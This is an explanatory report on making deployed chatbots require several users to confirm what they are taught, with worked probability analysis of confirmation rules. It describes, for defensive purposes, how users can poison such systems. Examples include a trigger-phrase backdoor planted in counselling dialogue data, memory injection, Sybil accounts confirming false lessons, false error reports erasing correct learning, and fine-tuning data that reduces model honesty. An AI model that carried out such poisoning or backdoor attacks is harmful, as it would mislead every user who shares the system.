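# Requiring several users to confirm what a deployed chatbot is taught

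## How a chatbot learns from its users and how they can mislead it

A chatbot is a program that people use by writing or speaking to it in ordinary language. Developers prepare most of what it can do before release, by writing rules and collecting examples for it to learn from. Some chatbots also keep learning after release, when users explain unfamiliar phrases, supply missing facts or correct wrong replies. Since one chatbot usually serves many people, a lesson from one user can change the replies all the others get. In *Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems*, the computer scientists Liu and Mazumder (2020) argued that chatbots should routinely learn this way. As a safeguard, they proposed keeping each new lesson in an unverified buffer until several other users have confirmed it.

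### One command and its label

Suppose a user tells a home assistant to "turn off the light in the kitchen" and nothing happens. The user's sentence is the command, and the operation the user wants the software to carry out is the action. In Liu and Mazumder's version of the example, the action is a function called SwitchOffLight, with a slot for the place that should hold "kitchen". The assistant already has this function but has no link between it and this wording. An action label supplies the link by marking the command as one that should trigger SwitchOffLight rather than, say, the function that changes a light's colour. The command and label together make up a taught example, and the user who supplied it is the teacher.

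A user can supply the label for a command by choosing from a list. The assistant displays its best guesses in plain words (switch on the light at a given place, change its colour, switch it off), the user picks one, and the assistant can ask a further question to settle which room. A user can also teach by demonstration, which takes less dialogue. If a command fails and the user switches the light off with an app or a remote control instead, the software's log records which function ran, and the assistant pairs that function with the failed command. This takes no extra effort from the user, but the assistant is guessing that the button press did what the command was meant to do. Users can also correct something the assistant has already learned. If the light comes on when it should go off, the user reports the mistake and the assistant drops or replaces the old label.

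The main argument for letting a chatbot learn from its users is that it saves labour. Developers label training data and compile facts by hand, at great expense, and still cannot foresee every way people will phrase a request. A user whose request the chatbot has just misunderstood knows what the words meant and has a reason to explain. Liu and Mazumder cite an earlier experiment in which a system matched commands to actions a modest 3.6% better when it could learn new wordings from users than when it could not. The gain from learning facts was larger. A question-answering chatbot put the right answer first 14.4% more often when it could collect three facts from the user about each unfamiliar thing instead of one.

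Much of the value of teaching a chatbot comes from sharing what it learns among users. Once somebody has taught the kitchen command, the same or a similar command works for everyone, but any mistake in the lesson is shared too. If the teacher picked "switch on" by mistake, the light comes on in every home where somebody later uses the phrase, and the people there had no part in the lesson and cannot see where the behaviour came from. This is a nuisance with a lamp, but Liu and Mazumder warn that wrong lessons might even lead to safety problems. Such problems are easy to imagine when the assistant also controls an oven or a front door.

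### Carelessness, misunderstanding, sabotage and poisoning

A careless demonstration is the simplest way for a chatbot to pick up a bad example. For example, a command for the kitchen light fails, and the user opens the app, taps the hallway light by mistake and walks off. The log correctly records what the user did, but it pairs the command with the wrong action. The user would reject this pairing on seeing it written down, and so would nearly anyone else.

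An honest misunderstanding is harder to catch than a slip of the hand because the user picks the option they intended. Someone says "it's too bright in here" and picks "switch off the light", which is what they want this evening. The assistant stores this as the general meaning of the phrase, although most people who say it would prefer the light dimmed or a blind lowered. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, studied a similar error in OpenClaw, an assistant that carries out tasks with software tools and keeps files of notes about its user between sessions. They generated ordinary 24-turn conversations that contained no attacks, then examined how the notes had changed. Often the assistant had turned a passing request into a standing default, for example by treating one waived confirmation as permission to stop asking.

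Xu and colleagues scored such changes to the assistant's notes by how far they loosened the need for permission, widened the use of tools or let the assistant skip checks. Ordinary conversations scored between 3.90 and 6.66, depending on the underlying language model, with higher scores being worse. The 6.66 came from MiniMax M2.7, where the most harmful of four matched versions with a planted malicious instruction scored 7.06, so the absence of an attacker made that model only a little safer. The scores measure what the notes contained, not any damage that followed. The notes also served a single user, so the experiment is evidence about how a misreading gets stored, not how it spreads. The researchers also built a remedy that needs no other users, in which a separate model inspects each change to the notes and undoes the dangerous ones. It brought the scores close to zero but raised many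 false alarms.

A user needs no skill to sabotage the assistant deliberately. He can teach it that "turn off the light in the kitchen" means SwitchOnLight. He can also report a mistake each time the kitchen light goes off as it should, until the assistant discards the correct label. Liu and Mazumder mention in half a sentence that incorrect feedback can erase old learning, but this possibility deserves more attention. A safeguard that inspects only new examples will miss it, because the harm comes from a deletion. Reports of mistakes therefore also need confirmation from other users, or a saboteur can use them to get around the safeguard.

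The best-known case of users getting a chatbot to misbehave is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for an audience of young Americans. On its website for the bot, Microsoft promised that "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. The company's first explanation, reported by Ingram (2016) in *Fortune*, was that "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Microsoft later blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

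Microsoft named learning as the cause but never disclosed how Tay learned. Many of the offensive posts came from users who told the bot to "repeat after me", which a bot can do without learning anything. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built this function in or Tay somehow acquired it. Microsoft also did not explain whether users' messages changed the model that answered everyone, were stored as phrases for later use, or only shaped the immediate reply. A rule that delays learning could have kept bad phrases out of a shared store, but it could not have stopped a bot from repeating whatever the last person typed. Tay therefore shows that hostile users will arrive quickly and in large numbers, but it is much weaker evidence about how a bot learns from them.

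Poisoning means deliberately supplying bad training data or stored knowledge to change how a system behaves. It includes crude sabotage, but some poisoners want one particular outcome and want everything else to keep working so that nobody investigates. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, tried this on a chatbot for psychological counselling. In their scenario, two conspirators play a person seeking help and a counsellor, and contribute a small set of conversations to the data a developer will use to train the bot. In these conversations, a certain expression, the trigger, leads the counsellor to recommend an intervention the conspirators favour. They never touch the model, and they need do nothing after its release because an ordinary user who happens to use the expression sets off the behaviour.

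The method worked on two open language models and two collections of counselling dialogues. One variant changed only the reply immediately after the trigger, while another kept repeating the recommendation through an open-ended conversation, even when the user hesitated or changed the subject. Ordinary counselling was largely unaffected. The filters that Xia and colleagues tried on the training data let nearly all the poisoned conversations through, which is not very surprising, since they had constructed the poisoned replies to fit the surrounding dialogue. The case differs from the kitchen light example because the conspirators contributed to a data collection and were not teaching a bot in daily use. It still shows how hard a confirming user's task could be, because plausible counselling, unlike the hallway mistake, does not look wrong to the people who read it.

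### Private notes, shared notes and retraining

How far a user's claim spreads depends on where the assistant stores it. Much of what users tell assistants now goes into private memory, a set of notes that the system consults only when talking to the same person. ChatGPT's saved memories work this way. According to OpenAI's help pages, users are notified when the system saves or updates a memory, and they can ask what it remembers, correct it, or delete particular entries. The pages also describe an option called "Don't mention this again", which makes the information come up less often without deleting its source. A false entry in such a memory mainly misleads the person it concerns, who is also best placed to notice it.

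The note a chatbot stores can differ from what the user said. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers examined the assistant's behaviour in a new one. Some of the stored notes made the claim sound more certain than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the assistants relied on the claim less.

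Shared memory holds notes that the system uses with a whole group. Copilot, the programming assistant of the code-hosting company GitHub, has both personal and shared memory. Before storing an entry, Copilot shows a prompt that identifies it as either a personal preference, visible only to that user, or a fact about the repository (the project's shared code), visible to everyone who contributes to it. GitHub (2026) introduced this notice in May. The company's engineers had already written in January that their biggest concern was outdated, incorrect or maliciously injected memories, and GitHub (2026) tested for this problem by planting facts that contradicted the code.

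Copilot guards against bad facts without relying on other users. It creates shared facts only in response to people who already have permission to change the code, and stores each fact with a pointer to the lines that support it. GitHub's documentation explains that Copilot checks those lines in the current version of the project before using the fact. This is sensible when there is something to check against, but no file records what people mean by "it's too bright in here", and other people's judgment may be the only test available for lessons of that sort. Some test becomes more necessary as a memory is shared more widely. Lin and colleagues warn that a bad entry can spread from one user's notes to an organisation's, or from one automated assistant to another through a common store.

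The widest route is periodic training, in which the developer collects conversations or ratings and uses them to adjust the model. OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user has left on a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", so a private note can contribute, in a small way, to the system that everybody uses. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) treats such updating from recent conversations as one way an attacker can reach a chatbot, by posing as a normal user. An owner can delete a wrong entry from a list of memories, but the effect of a bad conversation on a trained model is hard to remove because it is spread across millions or billions of numbers.

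A few bad conversations may be enough to mislead a chatbot that learns from its users. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical answers into ordinary training examples and used them for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. They then measured whether the model would contradict its own beliefs under pressure. With bad answers equal to 1% of the ordinary data, the honesty score of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell by 25% from its level before fine-tuning. Its scores on standard mathematics and programming tests held steady even with more bad data, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

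The 1% figure calls for some caution. The same share of bad answers made a similar model, Llama-3.1-8B, only 8% worse, and on a separate test of deceptive behaviour that model did not clearly get worse until the share reached about 30%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, puts the danger level at 1–5%, but it shares several authors with the earlier paper, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Cheruvu and colleagues also say 1% is enough to make a chatbot abusive, but they take that number from previous work, and their own experiments used 10% and 30%.

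A second experiment by Hu and colleagues came closer to learning from users, although language models played the users. They talked to an AI therapist and rated their satisfaction, and the researchers trained the therapist on the highest-rated conversations. Some users were "biased", meaning that their ratings could reward bad advice. The trained model behaved deceptively in 27.9% of test cases when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, and 28.8% when 20% were. The rate rose clearly only when half were biased, to 33.5%. A small minority of users may well be able to spoil a chatbot through their ratings, but the 10% result is too close to the noise to settle the question.

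## The proposal: an unverified buffer and confirmation by K users

Liu and Mazumder's proposal grew out of a program called CML (Command Matching and Learning), which turns typed commands into actions and learns new wordings from its users. *Building an Application Independent Natural Language Interface* (Mazumder, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes how CML works and reports tests on two small applications. CML has no unverified buffer, and what it learns from one user takes effect for everyone immediately.

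### How CML learns a new wording

The developer of an application first writes a few seed commands for each action the software can perform. A seed command reads like something a user might type, but with variables in place of specific details. In a home-lighting example from *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022), the action SwitchOffLight has the seed commands "Switch off the light in X1" and "Put off light in X1", where X1 can be any location. SwitchOnLight has the same pair with "on" instead of "off". Writing these commands is much less work than collecting training data for every new application, which was a large part of the design's appeal.

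When a user types a command, CML first tags the words that could fill a variable, such as "kitchen" for a location. Where it can, it uses two public databases of related words to replace unfamiliar words with synonyms that appear in the seed commands. If a command refers to things indirectly, as in "move the blue block to the left of D", CML calls helper functions to find which block is blue and which position is to the left of D. It then compares the result with the seed commands that take the same types of variables and picks the one with the highest score.

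One of the scoring rules, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words two sentences share by the number of distinct words in the two together. This can give opposite commands the same score. If someone says "kill the light in the kitchen", tagging turns it into "kill the light in X1". That shares four terms with "Switch off the light in X1" (the, light, in, X1), and the two sentences contain seven distinct terms, so the score is 4/7, or 0.57. "Switch on the light in X1" also scores 4/7. Unless the databases connect "kill" with switching off, CML has no basis for choosing between the two actions, and someone has to tell it which one is meant.

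CML therefore checks its guess by asking the user something like "Am I correct?" If the user answers yes or stays silent, it treats the guess as correct and waits for the next command. If the user answers no, it offers a list of actions, as in the kitchen light example, with the best match first. Once the user has picked one and confirmed the details, CML stores the original wording as a new seed command for that action. If nothing on the list is right, the user rephrases the command and gets a new list. After a set number of failed attempts, CML stops asking and learns nothing.

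One person's choice from the list is thus enough to change the program for everybody. Mazumder and Liu (2022) give an example in a draft of their book, *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*. As soon as the user picks an action for "turn off the light in the kitchen", the phrase becomes the seed command "turn off the light in the X". Users can easily pick the wrong line. Even Liu and colleagues, in one sentence describing CML, pair "power on the light in the bedroom" with SwitchOffLight, although their table gives the correct action.

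Treating silence as a yes makes such a slip harder to discover. A silent user may be satisfied, but may also have missed the question or given up and used the switch by hand. In CML, silence can't create a new seed command, because that takes an explicit choice from the list. But it leaves wrong matches uncorrected, so a bad seed command can keep triggering the wrong action in homes where nobody objects.

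### Tests with five students

Mazumder and colleagues tried CML on two applications. In Blocks-World, the user arranges coloured tiles on a grid, and in Webpage Design, the user places and edits images, buttons, titles and paragraphs. The researchers showed the available actions to five graduate students who did not know how CML worked, and asked them to write commands, including some that no available action could carry out. The students wrote 313 commands for Blocks-World and 206 for Webpage Design. The researchers shuffled the commands and ran them one by one, and the same students marked the results.

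| Scoring rule | Application | Accuracy without learning | Accuracy with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | Blocks-World | 67.73% | 68.69% |
| Jaccard similarity | Webpage Design | 80.58% | 83.98% |
| Word overlap weighted towards rarer words | Blocks-World | 67.41% | 67.73% |
| Word overlap weighted towards rarer words | Webpage Design | 81.06% | 83.01% |

These gains are small. With Jaccard scoring, the system got three more commands right out of 313 after learning from users, and seven more out of 206. Liu and Mazumder later quoted a 3.6% improvement from this work, which is close to the Webpage Design result but matches none of these figures exactly. Mazumder and colleagues point out that few commands in their collection resembled the newly learned ones, and they expect a larger benefit when many people repeat similar requests. That is plausible, but a study with five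 students could not show it.

Learning helped most with three Webpage Design actions that set, increase or decrease the size of something. All three take the same parameters (a dimension, an element and a number), so the software can tell them apart only by the wording. On these commands, accuracy with Jaccard scoring rose from 82.92% (34 of 41) to 90.24% (37 of 41). Switching a light on and switching it off pose the same problem, since both need only a location. Wrong lessons are also hardest for the software to detect in such cases. If a user labels "shrink the image by 5" as an increase, the parameters still fit, so they don't reveal the mistake.

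The tests did not cover wrong lessons. Nobody taught a false label on purpose, and Mazumder and colleagues do not report what happened if a student picked the wrong action by accident. Having the students mark the results was a fair way to check whether CML had understood them, but it could not show whether one student's lesson would have suited someone else.

CML failed on the command "get the ring shaped block out", partly because it did not know that "ring shaped" meant circular. A later version, which Liu (2021) presented in the talk *Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*, could learn new names for particulars as well as new commands. A false lesson about a name might affect every command that uses it. In the same talk, Liu said the group's work on learning facts assumes that users have good intentions and answer truthfully. CML's own precautions concern the user's patience. It limits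 the number of questions it asks, and when it has no good guess, it asks the user to rephrase instead of listing irrelevant options.

### From one choice to K confirmations

The buffer is meant to make that assumption about users unnecessary. Liu and Mazumder first proposed it in 2020, in a single paragraph that they repeated almost word for word in *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2021), a paper for the artificial intelligence conference AAAI. It also takes up one paragraph in the 2024 book of the same title.

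When a user teaches the assistant something, the assistant puts the new example in the unverified buffer. In later sessions, it asks other users whether the example is right while helping them with a related task. Once "K different random users" have confirmed the example, the assistant treats it as trustworthy, removes it from the buffer and begins to use it. In the 2020 version, the assistant uses confirmed examples for learning. The later versions add "or chatting", so the assistant could also rely on them directly in its replies. The book draft mentions storing facts as well as commands in the buffer.

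Suppose K is 3 and two people in different cities, Priya and Daniel, say "kill the light in the kitchen". The assistant doesn't recognize the command and shows each of them its list. Priya picks "switch off the light". Daniel taps "switch on the light" by mistake. The assistant does what each of them picked, so Daniel's light comes on, but neither choice becomes a seed command. The buffer now holds two taught examples with the same wording and opposite labels.

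Over the following week, other people ask the assistant to do things with their lights. After helping one of them, it asks whether "kill the light" means to switch it off. She says yes, which gives Priya's example its first confirmation. After two more users say yes, the assistant accepts the example and adds "kill the light in X1" to the seed commands for SwitchOffLight. From then on, the phrase works for everyone in any room.

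Daniel's example gets fewer confirmations. The assistant asks a user whether "kill the light" means to switch it on, and he says no. Another user is in a hurry and says yes without listening, and a third says no. With only one of the three confirmations it needs, the example stays in the buffer. In CML, Daniel's mistake would have immediately affected the assistants in other people's homes, whereas under this proposal three other users would have to make the same mistake first.

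No one seems to have tested whether this works with real users. The AAAI paper contains no experiments. The passage in Mazumder and Liu's book draft that sets out the proposal gives no test or value for K, and no title in the book's table of contents refers to checking lessons with other users. Two years after the proposal first appeared, Liu and colleagues still described CML as a program that learns immediately from one person, for the benefit of "this user or any other user".

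*Lifelong Knowledge Learning in Rule-based Dialogue Systems* (Liu and Mei, 2020) describes the nearest thing to an implementation, a fact-learning program called KAD (knowledge acquisition in dialogues). Its developer writes patterns that extract facts from what users say. If someone mentions having stayed in the Holiday Inn at 150 Pine Street, one pattern extracts the candidate facts that the Holiday Inn is a hotel and that it has this address. For each kind of fact, the developer also writes a question for other users, such as whether there is a hotel of that name at that address. KAD adds the fact to its store if "some other users" say yes, and deletes it if they give any other answer.

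Liu and Mei tested the extraction on 100 sentences from the web about restaurants and 100 about hotels. They report no errors, but this follows from writing the patterns by hand for kinds of facts they already knew. They did not have users answer the checking questions. KAD is therefore useful mainly as an example of how a developer might fill in the many details that Liu and Mazumder leave out.

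### What a developer would still have to decide

The proposal's most obvious omission is a value for K. Requiring a single confirmation would catch many slips like Daniel's, because most people would reject his label. A developer might want more confirmations for an assistant that also controls a front door, and could set K separately for each action according to the harm a mistake would do. A large K also delays correct examples for everyone. A regional expression may never be confirmed because too few users know it, and on a service with few users almost nothing would be confirmed.

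It also matters whether the teacher counts towards K. Liu and Mazumder speak of asking "other users", which suggests that the teacher does not count and that at least K + 1 people must agree before a fact is admitted. If the teacher did count, a K of 1 would provide no check. Liu and Mei rule out asking the current user to verify a fact, which is sensible because a saboteur would confirm his own lesson. KAD may ask the speaker to clear up a doubt, such as whether the Holiday Inn really is a hotel, but other people must still approve the fact.

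Liu and Mazumder require confirmations from different users, but the software can only distinguish accounts, and a malicious user could confirm his own teaching from several of them (Sybil accounts). A developer could count at most one confirmation per household or payment card, or accept confirmations only from accounts with a long history. Each of these rules would also exclude some honest users. For example, two flatmates who share a speaker might get only one confirmation between them.

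Liu and Mazumder specify what K confirmations achieve but give refusals no role. If a "no" has no effect, the assistant can keep asking about Daniel's example until three careless people have said yes, and given enough time even an absurd lesson may be accepted. In KAD, a single "no" deletes the fact, and so, on a literal reading, does a single "I don't know". This keeps out most errors but gives every confirmer a veto, so a hostile user could block good lessons as easily as a careless one could admit bad ones if refusals had no effect.

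A developer could choose something in between, such as letting each refusal cancel one confirmation, or discarding an example after a fixed number of refusals. The assistant could also ask anyone who says no what the phrase does mean, and store the answer as a new taught example. An answer about one example may also settle another. For instance, everyone who agrees that "kill the light" means to switch it off has in effect rejected Daniel's label, so asking them about his label would be unnecessary.

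Silence, at least, should not count as confirmation. CML's rule makes some sense when the user can see whether the right thing has happened. But a confirmer has less reason to respond, because the question is about someone else's command and the light is already as the confirmer wants it. If silence counted as a yes, the assistant would accept almost anything if it asked enough people who were not paying attention.

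The wording of the question affects how reliable a "yes" is. "Does 'kill the light' mean switch it on?" suggests an answer, and some people will agree out of haste or politeness. The assistant could instead show the confirmer the same list of actions it showed the teacher, and count a confirmation only if both pick the same action. This takes more effort, but the confirmer has to think about the phrase, and the question does not suggest a label that may be wrong. Liu and Mazumder already have the assistant ask later users open questions when it lacks an answer, such as what the capital of the United States is. They do not say whether it should check stored examples this way.

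A question asked later also lacks the context of the original conversation. Liu and Mei noticed this with hotels. A guest who mentions the Holiday Inn clearly means a particular one, but to ask someone else about its parking a week later, the assistant must first establish the address and include it in the question. Commands have a similar problem. For "kill the light in the kitchen", the assistant can leave out the kitchen and ask what "kill the light" means. "It's too bright in here" is harder, because the right action depends on the room and the time of day. The developer has to decide whether the assistant should ask what the teacher meant or what people generally mean. The general meaning matters here, because an admitted lesson applies to everyone.

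Liu and Mazumder want the confirmers to be random users but also to be engaged in a related task, and these requirements conflict. Someone who is dealing with a light is more likely to understand a question about lights and less likely to resent it. But if the assistant asks whoever gives a related command, a saboteur can confirm his own false label. He could teach it from one account and then switch lights on and off from three others until the assistant asks them about it. Choosing confirmers at random from all users would make this much harder, but it would interrupt people who are doing something else. A compromise would be to pick at random from everyone who has used the lights that month.

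Even then, the people who answer will not be a random sample. Mazumder and Liu accept that many users may not want to help a system learn, but expect that plenty will. Liu and Mei warn that too many questions will irritate people, so KAD queues its questions until a suitable moment. They leave open how KAD should recognise such a moment.

Before counting confirmations, the assistant also has to decide which wordings are the same example. CML's variables partly solve this by reducing "kill the light in the kitchen" and "kill the light in the hall" to one pattern, but they do not help with "kill the kitchen light" or "turn the kitchen light off". If the assistant treats every wording as a separate example, it has to ask about each one and few will reach K confirmations, but if it groups them too freely, users will confirm wordings they never saw.

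Jaccard similarity would be a poor guide for this grouping. It gives 0.57 to "turn off the light in X1" and "kill the light in X1", which mean the same, but 5/7, or 0.71, to "turn off the light in X1" and "turn on the light in X1", which mean the opposite. Any threshold low enough to group the synonyms would also group the opposites. For names, KAD compares spellings by counting the letter changes needed to turn one into the other, then asks the user whether, say, Panera is the same as Panera Bread. Counting letter changes would be just as risky for commands, because "on" and "off" are only two changes apart. Asking the user is safer but adds yet another question.

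Finally, the design must settle whether an example works for the person who taught it while it waits in the buffer. CML carries out the chosen action straight away, so Priya's light goes off the first time. If the buffer applies to her as well, the assistant will fail to recognise her command the next evening, and she may reasonably wonder why she bothered to teach it. The alternative is to apply the lesson at once on her own account and withhold it from everyone else until it is admitted. This seems better for most household commands, because she is the one who will notice if she has taught it something wrong. It is less suitable where several people share an account, or where a single wrong action could do serious damage.

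### Correcting a lesson after admission

Liu and Mazumder do not expect the buffer to catch every error, and write that "some wrong knowledge will inevitably be learned and stored". A system would therefore need to detect contradictions in what it has stored, and correct both the wrong item and everything it has inferred from it. They call these tasks challenging and offer no method for either.

When one of the group's question-answering programs cannot answer a question, it prompts the user for supporting facts and infers an answer from these and the facts it has already stored. Liu (2020), in *Learning on the Job*, explains that the program can store both the user's facts and its own conclusions. Suppose a user says that Stockholm is in Norway, and the program has already stored the fact that people in Norway pay in Norwegian kroner. It may then infer and store that visitors to Stockholm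 need Norwegian kroner. If someone later corrects Stockholm's location, the false conclusion will remain unless the program has recorded where it came from.

With such a record, the program could withdraw each conclusion that depended on the deleted fact, then any that depended on those, but it should keep conclusions that other facts still support. The program may also need to use an unconfirmed fact from the buffer to answer the user who has just supplied it. It should not then store the answer as established, because other users would receive conclusions drawn from the fact before it was confirmed.

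Some errors don't produce a separate conclusion that the developer can delete. One program that Liu and Mazumder describe uses stored facts to build a model that predicts whether a new statement is true. A false fact can skew its predictions about other statements, and the developer would have to rebuild the model without that fact. CML is easier to repair because it stores its lessons in a list of seed commands. If "kill the light in X1" is stored under the wrong action, deleting it there stops the assistant from using it, and the program has inferred no other seed commands from it. If the developer has also trained a language model on admitted examples, a list of those examples at least makes it possible to retrain without the bad ones.

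Noticing an error may be the harder part. The program can detect a conflict between Stockholm in Norway and Stockholm in Sweden only if it has a rule that a city belongs to one country. KAD lets a hotel name have several addresses, because a chain has several hotels, so an invented address would not conflict with the real one. Facts can also become false after users confirm them, for instance when a hotel closes. Liu and Mei leave conflicting, wrong and changing knowledge to future work. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a system must be able to find and revise its own errors, and that little work had been done on this.

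Users will notice some errors that the software misses, so the developer has to decide how the assistant should handle complaints. Leaving a disputed example in use until K people have rejected it would let the harm continue, but moving it back into the buffer at the first complaint would invite the false reports of mistakes described earlier. A developer might reasonably suspend a disputed command at once if it opens a door, but wait for more complaints if it dims a lamp.

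Mazumder and Liu also suggest a safeguard that does not depend on finding the error. In their example, a self-driving car detects a large stone in the road and asks its passenger what to do, and the passenger says it is safe to drive through. The car should refuse, because wrong information from a user should never be enough to cause a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a home assistant should not unlock the front door based only on a newly taught phrase, however many users have confirmed it.

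## How many confirmations are enough

Whether three confirmations are enough depends mainly on the false confirmation rate, which is the chance that a randomly chosen user confirms a wrong example. Liu and Mazumder do not estimate this rate or calculate how many wrong examples K confirmations would stop. The worked example below is this report's own calculation and starts from assumed figures.

Suppose 5% of users are hostile and confirm every wrong example and reject every right one. The other 95% are honest but give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Daniel has mislabeled "kill the light" as a request to switch the light on. If the assistant asks a random user to confirm his label, the chance of a yes is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, which is the false confirmation rate, e. About two-thirds of these false confirmations come from honest users. For Priya's correct label, the chance of a yes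 is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

### What to do with a "no"

Suppose K is 3, the teacher does not count towards it, and a single "no" rejects an example. Daniel's label then passes only if three people in a row say yes, and the chance of that is 0.145 × 0.145 × 0.145, or 0.3%. But Priya's label also needs three yeses in a row, and its chance of getting them is only 62.5%, so the assistant would reject more than a third of the good examples it is taught.

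If the assistant ignores every "no", it keeps all the good lessons but eventually admits all the bad ones too. Daniel's label would be admitted after about 21 askings on average (3 divided by 0.145), with a 17% chance of admission within 10 askings, 57% within 20 and 98% within 50. Raising K to 10 would only postpone its admission to about the 69th asking on average.

A developer can largely avoid both problems by rejecting an example at the second "no". Daniel's label can then pass with three straight yeses, or with three yeses and one "no" that comes first, second or third. Each of these three orders has a chance of 0.145^3 × 0.855, or 0.26%, which brings the label's total chance of passing to 1.1%. Priya's label has an 89.7% chance by the same calculation.

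| Effect of a "no" (K = 3) | Wrong examples admitted | Right examples admitted | Average answers used on a wrong example | Average answers used on a right example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "no" rejects | 0.3% | 62.5% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Two "no" answers reject | 1.1% | 89.7% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| "No" has no effect | 100% in the end | 100% in the end | 20.7 | 3.5 |

Suppose users teach the assistant 1,000 phrases and 100 of the lessons are wrong. If one "no" is enough to reject a lesson, the assistant accepts about 563 correct lessons and, on average, 0.3 wrong ones. If rejection takes two, it accepts about 807 correct lessons and 1.1 wrong ones. The additional correct lessons are well worth one extra mistake if the assistant controls lamps, but not if it controls a front door.

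The developer can also change K. A wrong example passes with probability e^K if one "no" rejects it, and e^K × (1 + K × (1 − e)) if rejection takes two.

| K | Wrong admitted, one "no" rejects | Right admitted, one "no" rejects | Wrong admitted, two reject | Right admitted, two reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 85.5% | 26.9% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 73.1% | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 0.30% | 62.5% | 1.1% | 89.7% |
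| 4 | 0.04% | 53.4% | 0.20% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 45.7% | 0.03% | 78.8% |

Requiring four confirmations and allowing one refusal works better than requiring three and allowing none. It lets through fewer wrong examples (0.20% against 0.30%) and many more right ones (84.4% against 62.5%), but a right example uses 4.3 answers on average instead of 2.6. Unless questions are very scarce, a developer who wants more safety should therefore raise K and allow one refusal.

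Making answers more accurate helps as much as collecting more of them. If a clearer question halved the honest error rate to 5%, the strict rule with K at 3 would admit only 0.09% of wrong examples, and the share of right ones admitted would rise to 73.5%. Test questions with known answers, which the word-reading service reCAPTCHA used, could also help by showing the developer whose answers to ignore. If 20% of users were hostile and the honest error rate stayed at 10%, the strict rule would admit 2.2% of wrong examples and only 37.3% of right ones.

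These percentages apply to a single attempt. If a saboteur can teach the same false label again after each rejection, the strict rule in effect ignores refusals, so the assistant has to remember what it has rejected. He can also try different false lessons. If each has a 0.3% chance of being accepted, he has an even chance of getting at least one accepted after about 227 tries, or only about 64 if it takes two refusals to reject a lesson. Limiting how many examples each account may have in the buffer would slow him down considerably.

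### When people make the same mistake

The calculation so far assumes that confirmers make mistakes independently. This is reasonable for slips of the finger but not for misunderstandings, because some phrases are much easier to misunderstand than others. Hardly anyone would agree that "kill the light" means to switch it on, but many people might agree that "it's too bright in here" means to switch the light off, even if most who say it want it dimmed.

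If one wrong example in ten is confusing in this way and 60% of honest users confirm it, they must confirm the other nine only 4.4% of the time for their average error to stay at 10%. With hostile users included, the chance that a user confirms a wrong example is 62% if it is confusing and 9.2% if it is not. Under the strict rule with K at 3, 23.8% of the confusing examples pass, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the others. About 2.5% of all wrong examples get through, eight times as many as before, although the false confirmation rate is still 14.5%.

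The extra errors arise because each yes to a wrong example suggests that the example is confusing. The first person has a 14.5% chance of confirming a wrong example. If that person says yes, the chance that the next one does too rises to 32%, and after two yeses it is 53%. If mistakes were independent, the chance would stay at 14.5%.

Asking more people also helps less when they share a misunderstanding. Raising K from 3 to 5 under the strict rule cuts wrong admissions by a factor of 48 when mistakes are independent, but by a factor of only 2.7, to 0.9%, in the mixed case. The developer would need 20 confirmations to keep a confusing example's chance of passing below one in 10,000, and only about 4% of ordinary correct examples would then pass.

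The better label may also do badly. If the 60% of users who accept "switch off" for "it's too bright in here" would reject "dim the light", the chance that a user confirms "dim the light" is only 38%. That label would pass the strict rule 5.5% of the time, compared with 23.8% for the wrong label, "switch off". For phrases like this, the assistant should probably ask what the user wants each time instead of looking for one meaning that suits everyone.

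Independence is also a condition of the best-known mathematical argument for trusting groups, the jury theorem published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a majority vote on a question with two possible answers, and assumes that the voters are independent and competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows.

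The confirmers in the original example meet both conditions, since each is right 85.5% of the time. A majority of three would be right 94.3% of the time, and a majority of five 97.6%. But the theorem does not cover a rule that requires K people to confirm without a single refusal, because that is not a majority vote. As K grows, this stricter rule rejects more wrong examples but also more right ones. At K = 10, only 21% of right examples would pass.

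Both conditions fail for the confusing examples. Most confirmers get these examples wrong, so a majority vote with more people would be more likely to accept them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence condition "notoriously violated" and blame it for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They use assumptions they consider easier to defend to prove that large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. This is a more realistic hope for the buffer, although it also depends on people being competent often enough.

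The assistant should not tell confirmers that two other people have already said yes, because some will go along with them. A leading question also pushes everyone in the same direction, so a list of actions is better here too.

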